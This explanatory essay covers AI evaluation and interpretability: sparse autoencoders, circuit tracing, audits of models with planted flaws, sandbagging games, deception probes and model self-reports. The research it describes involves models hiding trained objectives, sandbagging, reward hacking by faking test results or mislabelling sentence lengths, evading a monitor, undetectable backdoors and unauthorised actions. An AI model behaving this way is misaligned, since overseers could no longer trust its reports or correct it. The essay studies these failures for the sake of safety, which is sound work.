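Mint reports that the model had also become less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, an improvement that OpenAI had to weigh against the risk of unauthorised actions. An overall score could have hidden that trade-off. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The tests had worked as a control because the company had a standard for release and was willing to delay a product that did not meet it.

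Evaluators are cautious about claiming more than this. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research says it is very difficult to ensure that results "tell us much outside of the specific settings" of the test. Anka Reuel, who led the work on evaluation cards, says results vary more when testers move from a single model to a complete system, and then to several agents working together. Conrad Stosz of the research nonprofit Transluce still considers evaluations among the best evidence the industry has about safety. Mallen agrees that they can be informative, and thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat on tasks to pursue a long-term goal.

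METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more serious problems. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR does not think that conventional testing before release can show whether such a model behaves better or just hides its misbehaviour, and says that evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to find out.

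## Why can a model's behaviour not be read off its weights?

Nobody can go through a language model's weights and list the requests it will refuse, even though anyone who downloads an open model has all of its weights and can record the result of every multiplication and addition the software performs on a prompt. Together with the configuration, these calculations determine how probable each reply is. If developers could work out a model's behaviour from its weights, they would need far fewer tests.

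Programmers can often predict what a program will do by reading its source code. From the overtime rule in a payroll program, they can tell how it will treat every employee, including people the company has not hired yet. Large programs still surprise their authors, but people write them in parts and name each part to explain what it does. Training produces a model's weights without such explanations. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes a model's learned strategies as "encoded in the billions of computations a model performs for every word", and calls them inscrutable to the model's developers.

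Testing a model on every possible input is also infeasible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 text fragments allows 10⁵⁰ different prompts just ten fragments long.

Interpretability researchers therefore look for units that are easier to understand than single weights. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, and each position in the list is a neuron. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports that individual neurons often respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts. This keeps researchers from reading the list like named variables in a program, with each neuron standing for one thing, such as "this message mentions a medicine".

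### Three features in two neurons

The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer of a model represents more features than it has neurons. It can do this if each feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across several neurons, rather than to a single neuron.

Suppose that one layer of Larch had only two neurons but had to record three features of a customer's message: it mentions a medicine, it asks for a refund, and it is in capital letters. Training could give the features three arrows of length 1, at 120° to each other:

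medicine = (1, 0), refund = (−0.5, 0.87), capitals = (−0.5, −0.87).

The layer's activations are the sum of the arrows for the features that are present. To read a feature, the next layer takes the dot product of the activations with that feature's arrow, multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. It then sets any negative result to zero. The dot product of an arrow with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −0.5.

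| Features in the message | Activations | Medicine reads | Refund reads | Capitals reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Medicine and refund | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is present, its reading is correct. When two are present, each reads at half its true strength, because each arrow subtracts 0.5 from the other's reading. If a furious customer writes in capital letters to demand a refund for a medicine, the arrows cancel, and the layer's activations are the same as for a message with none of the features. The arrangement is efficient only as long as the features rarely occur together.

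Real layers have thousands of neurons, which leaves room for a very large number of directions almost at right angles to each other. Any two features then interfere much less than in the example, though many small overlaps can still add up. The first neuron in the example responds to all three features, so someone who studied it alone would find no clear meaning. For the same reason, an engineer who changed a weight connected to that neuron to strengthen Larch's refusals about medicines could also affect how it handles refunds.

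Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. They cite work in which neurons responded to several concepts even though the network had enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions, researchers need a way to find those directions without knowing in advance what they are. They train a second, smaller network, called a sparse autoencoder, to do this.

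1. Researchers run the model on a large body of text and record the activations, x, at one layer.
2. An encoder converts each x into a much longer list of feature strengths, f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.
3. A decoder adds up the features' directions in proportion to their strengths, to produce an approximate copy of the activations, x̂ = W₂f + b₂.
4. Training adjusts W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ to reduce the loss, ‖x − x̂‖² + λ∑fᵢ.
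5. A person or a language model reads the texts on which each feature is strongest and gives the feature a name.

The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error, which is small when the copy is close to the original. The second part penalises the total strength of the features, so that only a few are active on any piece of text. A larger λ produces shorter, more readable lists of active features but a less accurate copy.

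This trade-off affects which features the autoencoder finds. For the message about a refund for a medicine, the activations are (0.5, 0.87). The autoencoder can copy them exactly with "medicine" and "refund" each at strength 1, for a total of 2. It can also copy them with a single new feature, "refund for a medicine", which points in the direction (0.5, 0.87) and has strength 1, halving the penalty. If such messages are common, training may well favour the new feature, and the "medicine" feature will then be zero on a message that mentions a medicine.

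Barez and colleagues describe a feature for words that start with S that fails on the word "short" because a separate feature for "short" has taken over part of its direction. Researchers call this absorption. A larger autoencoder may also split one feature into several. The split is helpful if a feature for "bank" becomes one for investment banks and one for river banks, but it may instead produce several features that all respond to the word in any context. An auditor therefore cannot conclude from an inactive feature that the information is absent.

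The results also depend on choices unrelated to the model under study. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers train the same autoencoder on the same data with different random seeds, often fewer than half of the features match. Rare features are less stable than common, clear ones, which makes autoencoders less reliable for finding rare behaviour.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies, describes an experiment on artificial data with 128 known features. One type of autoencoder recovered 98.4% of them when it could use 20 features at a time, but only 23.4% when it could use 50. Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so the same check isn't possible there. Readable feature names can't replace that check, because in another experiment in the review, autoencoders trained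 on models with randomised weights sometimes got interpretability scores similar to those trained on real models.

### Tracing one answer through the model

A list of active features describes one layer's activations, but not how the model gets from a question to an answer. Circuit tracing, a method from Anthropic, links features into a chain of steps (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025, *Circuit Tracing*). The two main kinds of layer in a language model are attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which process the information at each position.

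1. They train a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to compute the MLP layers' outputs from their inputs using a small number of active features.
2. They put the transcoder in place of the MLP layers, which gives a replacement model built from features.
3. For one prompt, they copy the attention patterns from the original model and add error nodes, which are corrections for everything the transcoder got wrong. On that prompt, the result matches the original exactly.
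4. They calculate how much each active feature contributes directly to each later feature and to the output. The contribution is the feature's strength multiplied by the total weight of the direct paths between them.
5. They remove the weak connections, group similar features by hand, and draw the result as an attribution graph.
6. They test the graph by strengthening or suppressing features in the original model.

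In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's small commercial model. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model correctly answered "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence or worked out the state first. The graph had a path from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features, which combined with features for capitals to activate features that favour the output "Austin". It also had a shortcut that bypassed the "Texas" features, so both explanations were partly right.

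When the team suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When the team suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model gave answers that were not capitals. The team then replaced the "Texas" features with the "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

This is an advance over looking at weights, because the graph predicted the effects of untested changes. But Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and say that even those capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

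Measured errors help to explain why a model's behaviour cannot be read off its weights. The transcoder's average reconstruction error, where zero is a perfect copy, was about 11.5% for a small 18-layer research model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, even with 30 million features. When the researchers ran the small model's replacement without corrections, its most probable next fragment matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts that the original model got wrong or answered with high confidence, so the rate on ordinary text may be higher.

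Adding error nodes makes the outputs match but doesn't explain them, because nobody can interpret an error node. In one representative graph, only about 61% of the influence on the output came from the words of the prompt, and the rest came from error nodes. Matching outputs also don't establish that the two models work in the same way. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both, the effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

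Two of the failures matter particularly for safety. In one, the model refused a request for password-stealing software that was disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the graph could not show what had led to the refusal. In the other, the model chose among three possible years for the end of the Second World War. The graph linked the output "B" to the position of the correct answer but left out how the model had identified 1945 as correct. That step depended on attention, which the method copies without explaining.

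Researchers have since worked on some of these problems. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that lets outsiders produce graphs for popular open models. Two months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) described a way to explain attention patterns through features and add them to the graphs. Other researchers have changed the models themselves. Barez and colleagues describe a language model fine-tuned so that each attention component draws on only a few positions in the text, which simplified its graphs with little effect on its performance. Models trained with nearly all their weights at zero have much smaller circuits, but they need more computation to train, and researchers have struggled to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

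The computing required is another obstacle. Training the transcoders for a Google model with 9 billion weights took about 3,844 hours of computing on NVIDIA H100 chips, and their size grows roughly with the square of the number of layers. Barez and colleagues could cite only a few applications by 2026. The vendor of Larch could add a graph of one refusal to its model card, but even an accurate graph would cover only one prompt. Rewording the request can activate different features. Ameisen and colleagues found twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", and no feature was active on all of them.

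### From an answer back to the training data

Another way to explain an answer is to find the training examples that caused it. The definitive test is to retrain the model without a given example and compare the results. Doing this for every document in a large model's training data would take too much computation. Even a single comparison would need several runs, because changing the random seed also changes the model.

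Influence estimates predict the result of retraining without doing it. The calculation uses gradients, which record how much a small change in each weight would change the error on a given example. If N is the number of training examples, removing example z changes the error on an answer q by roughly

(1/N) · g_qᵀ H⁻¹ g_z,

where g_z and g_q are the gradients for the example and the answer. H is a table that records how a change in each weight affects the gradient of every other weight.

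Suppose a model with a single weight predicts delivery times, and training sets the weight to the average of ten past deliveries, which is 5 days. One of the ten took 14 days, and retraining without it would set the weight to 4 days. Here H is 1, so the estimated change in the weight from removing that delivery is (5 − 14)/10 = −0.9. This gives 4.1 days, which is close to 4 and requires no retraining.

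For a model with 8 billion weights, H would have 64 billion billion entries, so researchers have to use a much smaller approximation. They also need a gradient for every training example they consider, and computing these for the whole dataset takes about as much computation as one pass through it in training. The formula also assumes that training has settled at a minimum of the error and that removing an example would move the weights only slightly. Developers of large models often stop training before it reaches a minimum. Barez and colleagues conclude that it remains unclear whether influence estimates can reliably identify the data behind a particular capability.

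Training examples also affect each other. In one study that Barez and colleagues cite, adding one person's details to the training data increased the model's memorisation of other people's details about 7.5 times. Deleting some personal information could also make the model memorise more of what remained. A separate score for each document would miss such effects. In other experiments, a model picked up another model's bias by training on number sequences that the other model had produced. Anyone reading those sequences would have found nothing about the subject of the bias.

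Exact text searches need less computation and are easier to check. OLMoTrace looks for the longest passages in a model's answer that appear word for word in the model's training data. It uses a sorted index, so it can search trillions of fragments without reading them all. In an answer about Celine Dion, it found the phrase "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began" in the data. Such a match is good evidence that the model was trained on the phrase, but the model might have written it without that training. The search is much less useful for a translation or a chain of reasoning, where the answer may combine many sources without copying any of them. Outsiders can use it only if they have the training data, which many model cards do not describe.

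### What counts as an explanation

Researchers disagree about what an explanation of a model should achieve. Some want to know the mechanism, meaning which parts of the model produce a behaviour and how those parts interact. Others would accept any account that predicts or controls the behaviour. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat claims about mechanism and claims about prediction or control as needing separate evidence, because a feature can be useful for controlling a model even if the account of its role is wrong.

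A successful intervention can give a false picture of a model's mechanism. In a simple example with two neurons, neuron A is 1 when a message mentions a medicine and 0 otherwise, but no later part of the model uses it. Neuron B is always 0 in normal use, but changing it would change the answer. A researcher finds that the diagonal direction between A and B distinguishes messages about medicines from others. To test this, the researcher takes the value along that direction from a message about medicines and inserts it into the processing of a message that doesn't mention one. The activations change from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), and the change in B changes the answer. The researcher could easily conclude that the model uses this direction to recognise medicines, although it never did so before the intervention.

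The Dallas experiments are better evidence than this, because the team suppressed features that were already active and chose their labels before measuring the effects. But suppression can mislead in the opposite direction. If a model has two routes to the same answer, blocking either one may leave the answer unchanged, even if the model normally uses both.

Researchers also disagree about whether each model has one correct explanation. Many write about recovering a network's "true" features and treat splitting as a sign that their tools have not yet found them. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) rejects that assumption. Biologists explain an animal through its organs, cells or molecules, depending on what they want to know, and do not regard one level as the real one. On this view, a coarse feature for "bank" and several finer ones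 can all be legitimate, and researchers should judge a set of features by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention.

That answers the worry about splitting, but some explanations contradict each other. In the two-neuron version of Larch, "medicine" and "refund", both at strength 1, give the activations (0.5, 0.87), and so do the same two features at strength 1.5 with "capitals" at 0.5. The message contains capitals under the second account but not under the first. The later layers receive only the two activations, so no experiment on those layers can show which account is right. Anyone can check the message for capital letters, but for a feature that someone has named "suspicion", researchers would have to vary the message and see which account correctly predicts the new activations.

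If the goal is to predict a model's behaviour, looking inside the model has to work better than simpler methods, and so far it often does not. In one test of steering which language a model writes in, sparse autoencoder features scored 42.3, while a direction computed from the raw activations scored 84.5. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the two methods used different layers, so the autoencoder may not explain the whole gap. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which AI agents predicted how a model would behave if its situation were changed. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents with only the transcripts.

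## Can interpretability show that a model lacks a harmful tendency?

An auditor may be able to answer a narrow question about a model without explaining everything it does. A buyer of Larch might want to know whether it steers customers towards one pharmacy's products. Suppose an auditor finds features that respond to questions about medicines and make that pharmacy's name more likely in the answer. If suppressing them stops the recommendations, the auditor has good evidence of the tendency. If the auditor finds no such features, Larch may not have the tendency, or the auditor may have missed it.

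Finding nothing shows absence only if the search was complete, which would require four things:

1. The features account for everything the model computes. The error nodes in an attribution graph leave part of the computation unexplained, and a harmful tendency could be in that part.
2. The auditor recognises every feature that could cause the behaviour, and every combination of features, including those with innocent names.
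3. The search covers every input the model might receive. A feature that responds only to one rare phrase is inactive on all other prompts.
4. The live service uses the configuration that the auditor examined.

No current method meets the first three conditions for a large language model. Researchers therefore measure how often an incomplete search succeeds by training a flaw into a model and having other people or models look for it.

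### Audits of models with planted flaws

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to exploit errors in the scoring system that rewards answers during training, and then trained it to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but they also searched the training data and tried unusual prompts, so their success does not show that interpretability alone would have been enough.

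Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test to compare tools. They trained copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 flaws, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each flaw in two ways, using either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it. They then used two kinds of further training to stop the models from disclosing their flaws, which produced 56 models. An investigator agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 made 16 attempts per model with each set of tools. In each attempt, the agent questioned the model and made ten guesses about its flaw, and the attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

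The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which did not use the model's internals. That tool had a second language model write many varied openings, which the flawed model continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes another agent that found seven of ten planted flaws by holding hundreds of conversations in parallel.

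Tools that read or alter the model's activations helped clearly with only one of the four kinds of model.

| How the researchers planted the flaw | How they discouraged confessions | Average change in success rate from adding these tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents describing it | Training on answers that reveal nothing | +6.7 percentage points |
| Conversations showing it | Training on answers that reveal nothing | About zero |
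| Documents describing it | The same, plus penalties for confessing | −3.5 percentage points |
| Conversations showing it | The same, plus penalties for confessing | −3.8 percentage points |

Tools can reduce an investigating agent's success rate by distracting it. One tool altered the model's activations to make it more honest, but the model then often admitted to faults it did not have, and the agent wasted effort on them.

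Sparse autoencoders sometimes gave a useful lead. Using chat alone, an investigating agent found one model's scepticism of AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts. Adding an autoencoder raised this to 8, but the agent succeeded in 15 attempts with each of two tools that only varied the prompts. Other models faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results. The autoencoder revealed features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the flaw. A better investigator might have followed the lead, so the success rates depend on both the tool and its user.

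The rates also indicate how much a buyer can conclude from an audit that finds nothing. Suppose that one model in ten has a certain flaw, and that the auditor never accuses a clean model. If the audit detects the flaw 58% of the time, a clean result lowers the probability of the flaw from 10% to

(0.1 × 0.42) / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) ≈ 4.5%.

The tools' average success rate on the hardest kind of model in the test was 22.2%. At that rate, a clean result would lower the probability that a model has the harmful tendency only to about 8%.

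### False accusations

Auditors sometimes accuse clean models of having flaws, but Marks and colleagues' exercise and AuditBench did not measure how often, because every model in them had a planted flaw. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) included honest models in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* to find out. A model sandbags if it hides its abilities during a test. One team at AISI and its partner organisations prepared five models. Two did worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally but could have distracting habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

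A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers by varying prompts and examining the models' answers and activations. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and labelling all three honest models as sandbaggers. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it found the sandbagger it had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly.

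Training was more useful for removing the sandbagging than for detecting it. After training on a single correct answer to a test question, both sandbagging models performed at their full ability. A developer who only wants an accurate score can therefore train every model this way, without knowing which ones sandbag. But the same training sometimes also raised the scores of models that were not sandbagging, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging.

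Taylor and colleagues had only one team of auditors and ten models, including those from a practice round, so they give no general error rates. Their game shows that an audit report needs to include both how often the method finds a real flaw and how often it wrongly flags a clean model.

### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

Success rates at finding planted flaws may not apply to flaws that arise accidentally in ordinary training. Researchers usually plant a flaw by training the model on a narrow set of examples, which can leave obvious traces in its activations. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that this may make their models easier to audit than models whose flaws emerged more diffusely.

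How researchers plant a hidden rule in a model can also make a tool look worse than it is. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined models that other researchers had trained to follow such rules, for example about when to recommend buying a car. The original training had damaged the models' general abilities and reduced their chat quality to 85.7% of the base model's. When they planted the same rules in 80 models by a gentler method, most of this damage disappeared.

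Wang and colleagues then tested the logit lens, a tool that converts activations from a middle layer into the words the model is likely to produce. The tool's results improved most on the models whose general knowledge and chat quality had recovered most. In a separate set of 19 models, the correlation between general knowledge and the tool's success was 0.76. The tool may therefore miss a flaw in a damaged test model that it would find in a healthy one. They recommend checking that a test model still behaves like its base model in other respects before using it to judge interpretability tools.

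### Deception probes

An auditor who suspects a particular tendency can look for it directly with a probe, a small classifier that recognises one property from a model's activations. To build a probe for deception, developers

1. collect the model's answers and label each one honest or deceptive;
2. record the activations, x, that accompany each answer at one layer;
3. train a list of weights, w, and a number, b, so that the score w·x + b is high for deceptive answers and low for honest ones;
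4. choose a score above which the probe raises an alarm.

The score takes very little computation, so an operator can run the probe on every answer. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested how well simple probes recognised harmful intent in users' messages, compared with more elaborate classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features. The simple probes worked better, especially on kinds of message that were not in the training examples, and the team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

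In the sandbagging game, probes correctly flagged one of the sandbaggers as deceptive across many tests, and did better than methods that relied on answers alone. They also wrongly flagged honest models, partly because of quirks like the double negatives. A probe learns whatever separates its two sets of examples, which may not be deception.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that nobody has the right examples to test one. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. Labelling an answer as strategically deceptive requires knowing the model's beliefs and goals. The paper describes three ways researchers can get the label wrong.

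A model's misleading behaviour may be a learned reflex rather than part of a plan. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users called Alice probably has no plan to mislead them. A harder case is an experiment that rewarded a model for favouring certain nationalities in its summaries of loan applications and penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitor did not detect. It may have been hiding its reasons, or it may only have learned to write harsher summaries for some groups. To find out, researchers would have to vary the situation and see whether the behaviour depends on what the model takes its reader to believe.

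A model that lies in a test of honesty may be role-playing. One such test casts the model as a secret service agent who has to tell the President whether there has been a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also described its posture and facial expression, as if writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked it who was most likely to write prompts like those in the test, it often said an AI safety researcher.

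**The prompt may change what the model believes.** When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Alibaba's Qwen, the researchers found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. If Gemini had accepted the claim, "I am Qwen" was an honest answer.

If the labels are wrong, a probe's accuracy on them is little evidence of whether it detects strategic deception. A perfect detector of strategic deception would not flag a reflex mislabelled as deception, and the test would count this as an error.

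Smith and colleagues consider several possible replies worthwhile but insufficient. Researchers could train probes to detect statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its motive. Such statements are easier to elicit, but researchers would still need to know what the model believes. They could use cases in which the model writes out a plan to deceive before it answers, but a probe might learn to recognise the written plan and fail on a model that deceives without writing one. They could also study agents, whose actions may contradict their words, but any apparent deception would have more possible explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically in such settings at all.

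Another reply is that probes trained on simple deception may also work on strategic deception. Smith and colleagues accept this possibility, but they object that nobody can check it without confirmed examples, and that a developer would need good evidence before delaying a product because of an alarm.

Even perfect labels would not help if deception had no consistent internal sign. A chess program that searches through possible moves may often play a discovered attack, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. Its opponents can learn to expect this, even though no part of the program represents discovered attacks. Deception in a language model could similarly be a pattern of behaviour with no single mechanism behind it.

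These arguments have much less force against a probe with a narrower purpose. Larch's vendor could train one to recognise when Larch wrongly tells a customer that a refund has gone through, using the payment log to label the examples. Nobody would have to decide what Larch believes. Such a probe could be a useful control if an alarm sent the conversation to a member of staff. However, the absence of an alarm would be evidence only about false statements on refunds.

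### What a formal bound certifies

Mathematical proof could avoid the need for examples because it can cover every input in a defined range. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied it to sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which are networks that researchers use to interpret a model. An auditor who reads features from one of these networks learns about the model only to the extent that the network agrees with it.

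They first tested how stable the features are when someone rewords a sentence. They used stand-ins for five open models, from GPT-2 (124 million weights) to Gemma 2 2B (2.6 billion). For each sentence, they recorded the activations for several rewordings and defined a box in which each activation could vary between its lowest and highest recorded values. A program then searched the box for the point that changed the 20 strongest features most. The counts below are calculated from the average overlaps they report for the worst layer of each stand-in.

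| Change to the sentence | How many of the 20 strongest features remained |
|---|---|
| A synonym for one word | About 9 to 16 |
| Synonyms for all the main words before the one under study | About 2 to 12 |
| A language model rephrased the sentence | About 2 to 11 |

The most striking example is a request to "culture a sample" with laboratory equipment. Four of the eight strongest features for the word "culture" concerned biology, and all four dropped out at a point in the box built from trivial changes such as "somebody" for "someone". A safety filter relying on those features would have missed the request.

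Some points in the box may not correspond to any sentence, though, because the box allows combinations of values that no rewording produced. Real rewordings may therefore shift the features less than the search found. Some of the shift may also reflect the model itself. In GPT-2, changing one word to a synonym changed the model's prediction of the next fragment 21% of the time.

Ladner and Althoff then calculated a guaranteed limit on the disagreement. If F is the computation that the stand-in R replaces, the guarantee is that

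|F(h)ᵢ − R(h)ᵢ| ≤ δ

for every point h in the box and every position i in the output. For a sparse autoencoder, which copies activations, F(h) is simply h. The program calculates a range that must contain every possible difference, so the limit holds even for points that nobody has tried.

For the autoencoder at an early layer of GPT-2, the certified δ was below 1, but it was much larger at later layers. At layer 6, retraining the autoencoder with the proof in mind reduced the typical δ by about 90%, but it was still about 50 for boxes that typically extended only about 0.7 from their centre. Only two or three of the 20 strongest features were guaranteed to stay in the top 20. Most of the detailed results are for GPT-2. The method also produced limits for autoencoders of the four larger models, but these were looser.

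Such a certificate covers one layer at a time, for activations close to those from a sample of Wikipedia sentences. It limits how much the stand-in and the layer can disagree, but doesn't limit what the model may write. Ladner and Althoff hope to link the layers into a proof about a whole model, but the boxes they can handle are still too small, by a factor of about five at layer 6 of GPT-2. They also point out that a faithful stand-in may have no feature for some unsafe property, and an auditor would then never see that property.

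A malicious developer could make a harmful tendency even harder to find. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of the model's answers can find. They also proved that, for some simple kinds of network, inspecting the weights would not reveal it either.

### The dispute over assurance

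Some researchers expect interpretability to provide assurance that testing cannot. If a capable model behaved well whenever it recognised a test, its answers could be identical to an honest model's, and the difference might show only in its internal activity. This is a good reason to do the research, but it does not show that the research will succeed. In the sandbagging game, auditors who could read the activations still accused every honest model.

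Others regard interpretability as one imperfect safeguard among several. Barez and colleagues discuss how evidence about a model's internal mechanisms can complement behavioural tests, and Smith and colleagues think that a deception detector with any signal at all could reduce risk. How much a second safeguard adds depends on whether it misses the same flaws as the first. If tests and an internal search each miss 40% of flaws, together they miss 16% when their misses are independent, but still 40% when they miss the same flaws. AuditBench gives some reason to fear overlap. On the models that were hardest to audit, no tool of either kind raised the agent's success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over ordinary chat.

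The sceptics doubt that the work has much practical value. They can cite AuditBench, where varied prompts beat every internal tool, and Google DeepMind's disappointing results with autoencoders. Those results count against particular tools more than against internal access in general. The simple probes that beat the autoencoders also read activations, and in the sandbagging game probes provided evidence that the model's answers did not. Sheshadri and colleagues also had to filter the raw readings, which were too long and noisy for an agent to use, so better software may improve the results.

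On present evidence, interpretability tools are worth using because they can find flaws that ordinary questioning misses, but their error rates vary too much between models to justify a general assurance that a model lacks a harmful tendency.

### What a card could say

A model card could still report a search truthfully if it described the search and its error rates. For Larch, an entry with invented figures might read:

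> In March, an outside firm with access to the weights and training data spent 160 person-hours searching version 7 for a tendency to favour one pharmacy's products, and did not find it. Using the same methods, the firm found the tendency in 14 of 20 copies in which we had planted it, and wrongly reported it in 3 of 20 clean copies.

This entry names a definite tendency and lets readers judge the result. A buyer who had estimated a 10% chance of such a bias could lower that estimate to just under 4% if a natural bias would be as easy to find as the planted ones. The firm would strengthen the entry by planting the bias in several ways and reporting the lowest success rate. It should also test the copies without knowing which are clean.

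The card could not truthfully say that "interpretability analysis confirms that Larch has no hidden objectives", because the firm searched for only one tendency, and its success rate for that tendency does not apply to others.

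## Can a model be trusted to report its own properties?

A model's report about itself is evidence only if the answer would have been different had the fact been different. Language models learn from text in which people describe their own thoughts, and they can produce similar descriptions whether or not they have access to the facts. This limits what an auditor who finds no harmful tendency in a model's activations can learn by asking the model about it. It also limits what a buyer can learn by asking Larch who developed it, whether it favours one pharmacy's products and why it refused a request, even though Larch would answer each question fluently.

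### Four causes of a false self-report

A model has no direct access to some of its own properties, such as its temperature setting. The inference software applies this setting after the model has computed its probabilities, so the model can learn about it only from the resulting text. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song and colleagues (2025) had models write a sentence at a high or low temperature and then judge which setting had been used. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), the models generally reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when asked for a "factual" sentence. Another model that read the same prompt and sentence could infer the temperature just as accurately.

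**A model may repeat its training text.** *Just Ask* (2026) questioned 41 models, and 11 of them (26.8%) named the wrong developer. Five named OpenAI, four named DeepSeek and four named Anthropic, with some changing their answer between questions. This is probably because their training data contained text from these companies' models. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) describes an older case in which Google's chatbot Bard confirmed in Chinese that Baidu had developed it and denied that Google had. *STEMMA* (2026) tried to get models to change what they said about their identity, and also found that most wrong claims named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

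A model's description of itself may be a set answer that its developers trained it to give. For example, chat models often learn to deny having thoughts or inner states, and may then give the same denial whatever is happening inside them. A set answer can still be true, as when a model correctly calls itself a transformer, the standard design for language models, because its developers trained it to say so.

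A model may give a false report because doing so serves an aim, such as earning a reward. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a model that had to write a letter in sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. Another model graded the letters but was bad at counting, so the first model learned to earn a reward by putting "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. In its written reasoning, the first model had noted that the counts might not be exact.

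Any of these causes could produce the same false sentence, so an investigator has to change something and see whether the answer changes.

| Suspected cause | What the investigator changes | Result that supports the suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| No access | The fact, while the visible text stays the same | The answer stays the same, and other models guess as well |
| Training text | The language of the question, or the training data | The wrong answer changes too |
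| Set answer | The training that taught the answer | The answer changes although the fact has not |
| An aim | What the model gains from the false answer | The model answers correctly when it gains nothing by misleading |

An outsider can vary the language and sometimes the incentive. The other changes require access to the weights or the training data, so they usually need the developer's help. Causes can also combine. For example, a model that cannot detect its sampling temperature may guess the answer that its training rewarded.

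### Tendencies learned in fine-tuning

Models can sometimes describe themselves accurately without training in self-description. Betley and colleagues, who ran the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o, also reported in 2025 that fine-tuned models could describe tendencies that their training examples demonstrated but never stated. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated three of these experiments on open models. They fine-tuned one model to prefer risky gambles, one to write insecure code, and others to play a game in which they steered the conversation until the other player said a secret word. They then asked the models questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?"

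The answers matched the training in 100% of cases for risk, 85% for insecure code, 66% for the secret word "ring" and 56% for "spring". The published results give no rates for the models before fine-tuning, which matters because a one-word answer can be right by luck. The researchers also altered a model's activations with the pattern for the wrong tendency, and only about 10% to 22% of the answers then matched, which partly substitutes for the missing rates.

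Bozoukov and colleagues found a simple mechanism. They changed the weights in a single layer and could reproduce nearly all of the effect by adding one fixed list of numbers to the activations. A pattern that makes a model more likely to choose risky options may also make it more likely to say "risk" when asked about its preferences. Its description of itself would then be correct even if it had not examined its own behaviour.

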